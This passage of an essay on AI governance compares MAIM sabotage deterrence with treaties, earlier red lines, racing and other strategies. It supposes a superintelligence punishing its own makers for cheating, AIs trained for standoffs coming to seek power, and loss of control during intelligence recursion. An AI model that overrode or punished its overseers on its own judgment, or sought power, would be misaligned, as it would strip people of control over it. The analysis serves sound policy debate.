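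A joint project could hold a world assembly. If organisers drew a thousand members in proportion to population, about 170 would be Chinese and about 40 American, and the US government seems very unlikely to agree to be bound by the result. An assembly split equally between Americans and Chinese might be easier to negotiate, but it would leave out most of humanity.

Majorities can also be wrong. Past majorities approved of things most people now condemn, such as denying women the vote. Deliberation may help, and later assemblies could correct earlier ones if the AI still accepted updates. The legal duties in the FAQ would rule out only abuses that the law already forbids.

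A majority can even contradict itself when none of its members does. Suppose three citizens rank liberty, security and prosperity:

1. The first prefers liberty to security, and security to prosperity.
2. The second prefers security to prosperity, and prosperity to liberty.
3. The third prefers prosperity to liberty, and liberty to security.

Suppose three people vote on which values an AI should put first. By two votes to one, they prefer liberty to security, security to prosperity, and prosperity to liberty. No assignment of utilities to the three values can reproduce all three results. Mazeika and colleagues count this kind of loop as incoherence in a model. Somebody has to decide how to break the loop, and that person gains some control over the AI's values.

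Whoever runs the training has much more control. The method in *Utility Engineering* copies the preferences of whatever "target entity" the developer specifies, so a developer could use it to install an assembly's votes, a president's wishes or its own preferences. Who is in charge therefore matters more as value training improves. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. They would need more than that capacity to make a government obey an assembly when the government's superintelligence could help it ignore the assembly.

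### Why uncertain values matter for deterrence

Doubts about an AI's values give other countries more reason to fear it, but the effect is smaller for countries that already fear its owner. In the invented example from section 2, a rival would lose 80 units under the leader's domination and 100 if control of the AI were lost. Raising the chance of losing control from 5 to 50 per cent increases the rival's expected harm only from 81 units to 90. For an ally that would lose just 5 units under the leader's domination, the same change raises expected harm from about 10 units to more than 52. If nobody can be sure what a superintelligence will value, even countries that trust the government that owns it have reason to want the project stopped.

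The same doubts make the project less attractive to its developer. In section 6, a government that saw a 40 per cent chance of losing control valued a finished project at 200 units, and sabotage that worked 80 per cent of the time could deter it. If better training cut the risk to 5 per cent, the project would be worth 900 units, and sabotage would have to work about 95 per cent of the time. Progress in controlling AI could therefore weaken deterrence, because it would make racing more tempting without much reducing a hostile rival's fear.

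Giving an AI human values would calm the rival only if those values included treating other countries decently and the rival could check this. If China expected a well-behaved American superintelligence to do it only 20 units of harm, its expected harm at a 5 per cent risk of lost control would fall to 24 units, barely more than the 20 units of retaliation that sabotage might bring in section 2. But China would have to trust that tests in one setting predicted behaviour in others, and that Washington would not retrain the model after the inspectors left.

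The standoff is meant to end in a slow recursion under international supervision, which depends even more than the standoff does on being sure of the AI's values. Hendrycks and colleagues want the risk to stay near Compton's limit of three in a million (section 8). To be 95 per cent confident of that from testing alone, the supervisors would need about a million independent trials without a failure, all under conditions like those the superintelligence would eventually face. No trial can fully reproduce a situation in which the AI no longer needs anyone's approval.

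Supervisors who insisted on the limit would therefore need a much better theory of how AIs acquire values. The standoff would have to continue until they had one, and at the 5 per cent annual risk of failure used in section 8, deterrence would have a 21 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. If the supervisors relaxed the limit instead, countries outside the project would have the same reason to sabotage it as to sabotage a rival's project.

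## What have critics proposed instead?

Most of MAIM's critics accept that governments will act if a rival starts building a superintelligence. They disagree about what should replace a last-minute threat of sabotage. Some would threaten earlier, or write the threat into a treaty. Others would have the United States defy the threat, or win the race before a rival could carry it out. These proposals face much the same tests as MAIM. Governments must be able to detect a violation in time and stop it, the violator must believe they would, and leaders must prefer the arrangement to a race.

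### Drawing the line earlier

MIRI suggests drawing the red line well before intelligence recursion, at things a developer would need first, such as factories for advanced chips or large concentrations of computing power. It also wants to deter countries from developing advanced AI at all, whereas MAIM would deter only the most dangerous projects. MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some of AI's benefits.

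Chip factories and large datacentres are much easier to see than a change in who designs the experiments inside them. Rivals would also have more time, because a country that still has to build its chip industry is years from a superintelligence. They could try several kinds of pressure before turning to force, whereas delaying a nearly finished recursion by a few months may achieve little.

The threat would be harder to believe, however, because an early violation is less dangerous. In the invented example from section 6, a rival expected 500 units of harm from a finished project. A cyberattack had a 40 per cent chance of success and was expected to bring the rival 100 units of harm. If a new datacentre had only a 10 per cent chance of leading to a superintelligence, the attack would avert just 20 units of expected harm, so the rival would have no reason to launch it.

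Large datacentres also already exist, so a line drawn there today would require their owners to dismantle them or stop training models in them. That is compellence in Schelling's sense, which is harder than deterrence (section 1). An agreement could ease both problems, because owners would have time to comply and would know in advance what their rivals considered a violation.

### A treaty with force behind it

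In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". His colleagues at MIRI later drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses the draft, which is more than fifty pages long.

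The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1, the model that surprised American officials in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train an equally capable model the same way. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

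Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. They call this regrettable but necessary, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. By a rough calculation, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s, each sustaining 500 trillion operations a second (about half its rated speed), would need four years to reach the 10²⁴-operation limit. After four more years of algorithmic progress at that rate, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in under three weeks.

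Inspectors would monitor the chips, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies together have about 5,000 technical researchers, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. That group is small enough to track, at least in countries that cooperate. A government that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection. If the coalition's executive council ordered one, the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the order.

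But the council must order such inspections by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. A government whose request was vetoed would have to rely on its own spies, as it would under MAIM, although the veto would be a fairly clear warning.

A member with credible evidence that someone was building a superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. These are meant to be a last resort after measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. Scher and colleagues call this deterrence "core" to the agreement. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have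 to give up or disable its AI chips, and it would still face attack if it tried to build a superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues object to a moratorium because "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". That is a good objection to a voluntary pause but not to this draft treaty, which provides for much the same attacks as MAIM. An attack under the treaty should be less likely to lead to war than one that follows a bare threat, because the target has agreed to the ban on superintelligence and promised to tolerate enforcement. But a nuclear power willing to break the ban might also break its promise not to retaliate.

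Some supporters of a ban put less emphasis on force. Andrea Miotti, founder of the nonprofit ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in 2026 for a "trust but verify" prohibition, with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build a superintelligence. He compared it to nuclear non-proliferation, which also looked politically impossible, and noted that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is less reassuring if the aim is to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stronger barriers to leaving, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

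The largest obstacle is political will, which Scher and colleagues admit does not exist. They also admit that the United States would give up its lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeat the admission about political will in the version published in conference proceedings the following July. A pause by the United States alone would not solve the problem, because they expect that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

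They therefore outline a gradual approach. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later, the two countries would exchange confidential lists of their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The incident channel of September 2026 (section 7) would fit among the early steps.

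The gradual route is more realistic, but delay makes the treaty harder to enforce. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably too weak to advance superintelligence research much by themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on stopping new training. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development (section 4). If existing models can do much of the research, inspectors also have to watch what those models are working on, which is harder and more intrusive.

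Barnett and Scher suggest a smaller commitment. Governments would build an "Off Switch" now, which is the technical and legal ability to jointly halt AI development, and decide later whether to use it. Governments that disagree about the danger could still agree to this, but they would have to accept chip tracking and inspections before agreeing on their purpose.

### Refusing to be deterred

The United States could also reject MAIM and try to make sabotage fail. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy of hardening American AI projects, hiding their progress and committing in advance to massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks firm agreement on red lines and escalation. It would keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory, while accepting MAIM might mean giving up a chance to use AI to make the world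 order more liberal and democratic.

In the example from section 6, the rival launched a cyberattack because it had a 40 per cent chance of success and only a 5 per cent chance of starting a war. If better defences cut the chance of success to 20 per cent and the threat of retaliation raised the chance of war to 15 per cent, the attack would be expected to avert 100 units of harm and cause 300. The rival would then leave the project alone.

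That assumes the rival's fear stays the same. Secrecy and buried datacentres could convince the rival that the United States was preparing to dominate it. If its estimate of the harm then rose from 500 units to 2,000, the same attack would avert 400 units and become worthwhile again. The strategy therefore works only if it reduces the rival's incentive to attack by more than the added fear increases it.

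The transition would be especially dangerous, because fortifying a large datacentre takes years (section 5) and a rival that noticed the construction would have a reason to strike before it was finished. The reader who defended *Superintelligence Strategy* in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that a state could threaten to sabotage any large underground datacentre for this reason. The United States would also have to persuade China that it would start a major war over a damaged datacentre, and that threat is at least as hard to believe as China's threat to damage one.

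American voters may accept refusal more readily than any other strategy, since it requires no concession to China. But China could adopt it too, and the two countries would then race with less knowledge of each other's progress. Refusal also offers no protection against loss of control, because a project that no rival can stop can attempt an intelligence recursion, however dangerous outsiders think that is.

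### Racing for a monopoly

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for winning the race in a 2024 forecast of the coming decade. He wrote that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, identify four assumptions behind the case: that human-level AI is feasible soon, that sole control of it would be decisive, that a country's security depends on who gets it, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be.

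They also give three arguments that strengthen it. Well-behaved AI could cure diseases and speed up growth, so every year of delay postpones those benefits. An intelligence explosion could quickly turn a small lead into a decisive one. And safety researchers may need very capable models, both as subjects and as assistants, so slowing AI might slow safety work almost as much. This last argument is the most serious for anyone who supports a pause, because the extra time would be much less useful if researchers had only older models.

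As of July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum counted most leaders of the top AI companies, and some politicians, among the supporters of racing. They cite statements by Altman and by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that democracies should develop such AI before authoritarian states do. President Trump's wish in September 2026 to preserve American leadership (section 7) partly resembles this view, though staying ahead is a much smaller aim than gaining a lead no other country could resist.

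A monopoly does not depend on a red line or a rival's consent, but it does depend on many other things going right. Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for an American national project. It would have to stay ahead, keep its AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, keep control of what it built, turn its lead into decisive power, and prevent a power grab at home. Even if the project had a generous 90 per cent chance of meeting each challenge, independently of the others, it would meet all seven only 48 per cent of the time. The challenges are not really independent, since a large lead would help with several of them.

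Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the intelligence explosion that might deliver a monopoly also makes it more likely that nobody will control the result. An American sprint could also start a race with China if one was not already under way. They cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment showed China pursuing such a race.

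Hendrycks and colleagues mention a milder version of monopoly, in which an international consortium would lead AI development. They compare it to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, and say policymakers have shown less interest in the consortium. Its members would have little reason to sabotage their own project, so it resembles the joint project that is supposed to end the MAIM standoff, but it would start without first using threats to bring the members together.

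### Combining threats with cooperation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want governments to rely mainly on cooperation and perhaps to use carefully designed deterrence for a while to prevent a race. Governments could agree to halt the most dangerous work or, less ambitiously, to require safety tests and monitoring for dangerous abilities. They could also do safety research together.

These agreements would need enforcement, as the paper's own game shows. When the game includes the chance that winning the race would not bring dominance, each country scores 3 if neither races, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. A country that is sure its rival won't race gains nothing by racing. If it has any doubt, racing is the better choice, because it would score 1 instead of 0 if the rival raced.

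A penalty for racing can reverse this. If every country that raced lost 2 points, racing alone would score 1 and racing together would score −1. Holding back would then be better whatever the rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution against relying heavily on the exact scores, and they concede that few concrete proposals exist for penalties strong enough to restrain a major power. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. If those were too weak, governments would again be considering sabotage.

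Rewarding countries for restraint could reduce the penalty needed to deter them. MIRI sees promise in combining threats with inducements and credible commitments to share the benefits of AI. Its researchers' draft treaty does some of this. Countries that joined could keep making, buying and using AI chips under supervision, while outsiders would find it very hard to buy them. This gives small countries a strong reason to join, but a weaker one to China, which is building its own chip industry.

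A long period of deterrence could also make cooperation on safety harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the worry that governments in a standoff would train their AIs to outmanoeuvre a powerful adversary, which could encourage the AIs to seek power for themselves. They are unsure how much difference this would make, since governments would train AIs to favour their own side even without a standoff.

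### Letting the superintelligence punish cheats

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, October 2026) proposed that governments, companies and the public openly agree that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained by it. The superintelligence would enforce this rule. If it shared ordinary human values and learned that its makers had cheated to build it, it could punish them or refuse to reward them. The agreement would be so widely known that developers would find it hard to keep it out of the AI's training data.

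This needs no inspectors or missiles, and even a government running a secret project would have to worry about it. But a government that expects its superintelligence to follow orders has little to fear. In section 6, a government that expected to gain 1,000 units held back only if sabotage worked about 95 per cent of the time. Suppose it now sees an even chance that its superintelligence will cause it a loss of 1.2 times that gain. Its expected gain falls to 400 units, but sabotage still has to work 89 per cent of the time to deter it.

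Manheim replies that an AI with no regard for promises or widely shared norms would be untrustworthy, so building one would be self-defeating. A leader who valued obedience above everything might disagree. Manheim thinks the proposal should shift incentives toward cooperation at least marginally, and that widespread agreement would shift them completely. The rule doesn't specify what counts as cheating, so it would still have to supplement some other agreement.

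### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What governments must observe | What they must enforce | What happens if one side cheats | Relation to MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Projects such as an intelligence recursion | A stop to those projects | Rivals sabotage the project and may escalate | The original |
| Earlier red lines | Chip factories and large datacentres | Limits on building or using them | Rivals apply pressure or sabotage, with more time to act | Repair |
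| Treaty | Chips, training runs and researchers | Limits on training and research | Others inspect, impose sanctions, then use force | Repair if force backs it, otherwise a rival |
| Refusal | Attacks on their own projects | Retaliation for those attacks | There is no agreement to break, and both sides may race | Rival |
| Monopoly | Other countries' progress | The winner's terms | Others may race, sabotage the leader or go to war | Rival |
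| Deterrence with cooperation | Compliance with agreed rules | Penalties larger than the gains from cheating | The cheat loses benefits and faces sanctions, perhaps sabotage | Repair |
| Punishment by the superintelligence | Little, but the AI must find out who cheated | Nothing until the AI exists | The cheat loses its gains if the AI shares the norm | Supplement |

Barnett and Scher rate the risks of some of these futures. They give a world of sabotage threats a high risk of war and a medium risk of losing control of AI. They rate an American national project high on both risks and an internationally agreed halt low on both. These ratings are their own judgements, and a low risk of war seems optimistic for a halt that may depend on airstrikes. That rating is more plausible once the major powers have accepted the halt than while some of them are still trying to impose it on the others.

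Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the alternatives to MAIM are worse. They think a hidden and heavily fortified race would risk panic and uncontrolled escalation, and that most states would rather be able to see and disrupt one another's projects than join such a race. They also think a workable halt would need the inspections and threat of sabotage that MAIM provides (section 2).

The case for deterrence is strong against refusal and monopoly, which remove the restraints on a dangerous project and give rivals more reason to panic. It is much weaker against the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, because the treaty includes both inspections and force. Abecassis, a co-author, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say that better transparency could support earlier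 red lines. The two camps differ mainly over how much AI development to allow and whether the threats should come before or after the agreement.

Iran's nuclear programme offers some evidence on that last point. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions several times, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on the programme in return for relief from most of the sanctions. Pressure can therefore lead to an agreement, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope. But the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran later exceeded the limits, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Iran was also far weaker than the countries pressing it, which would not be true of China or the United States.
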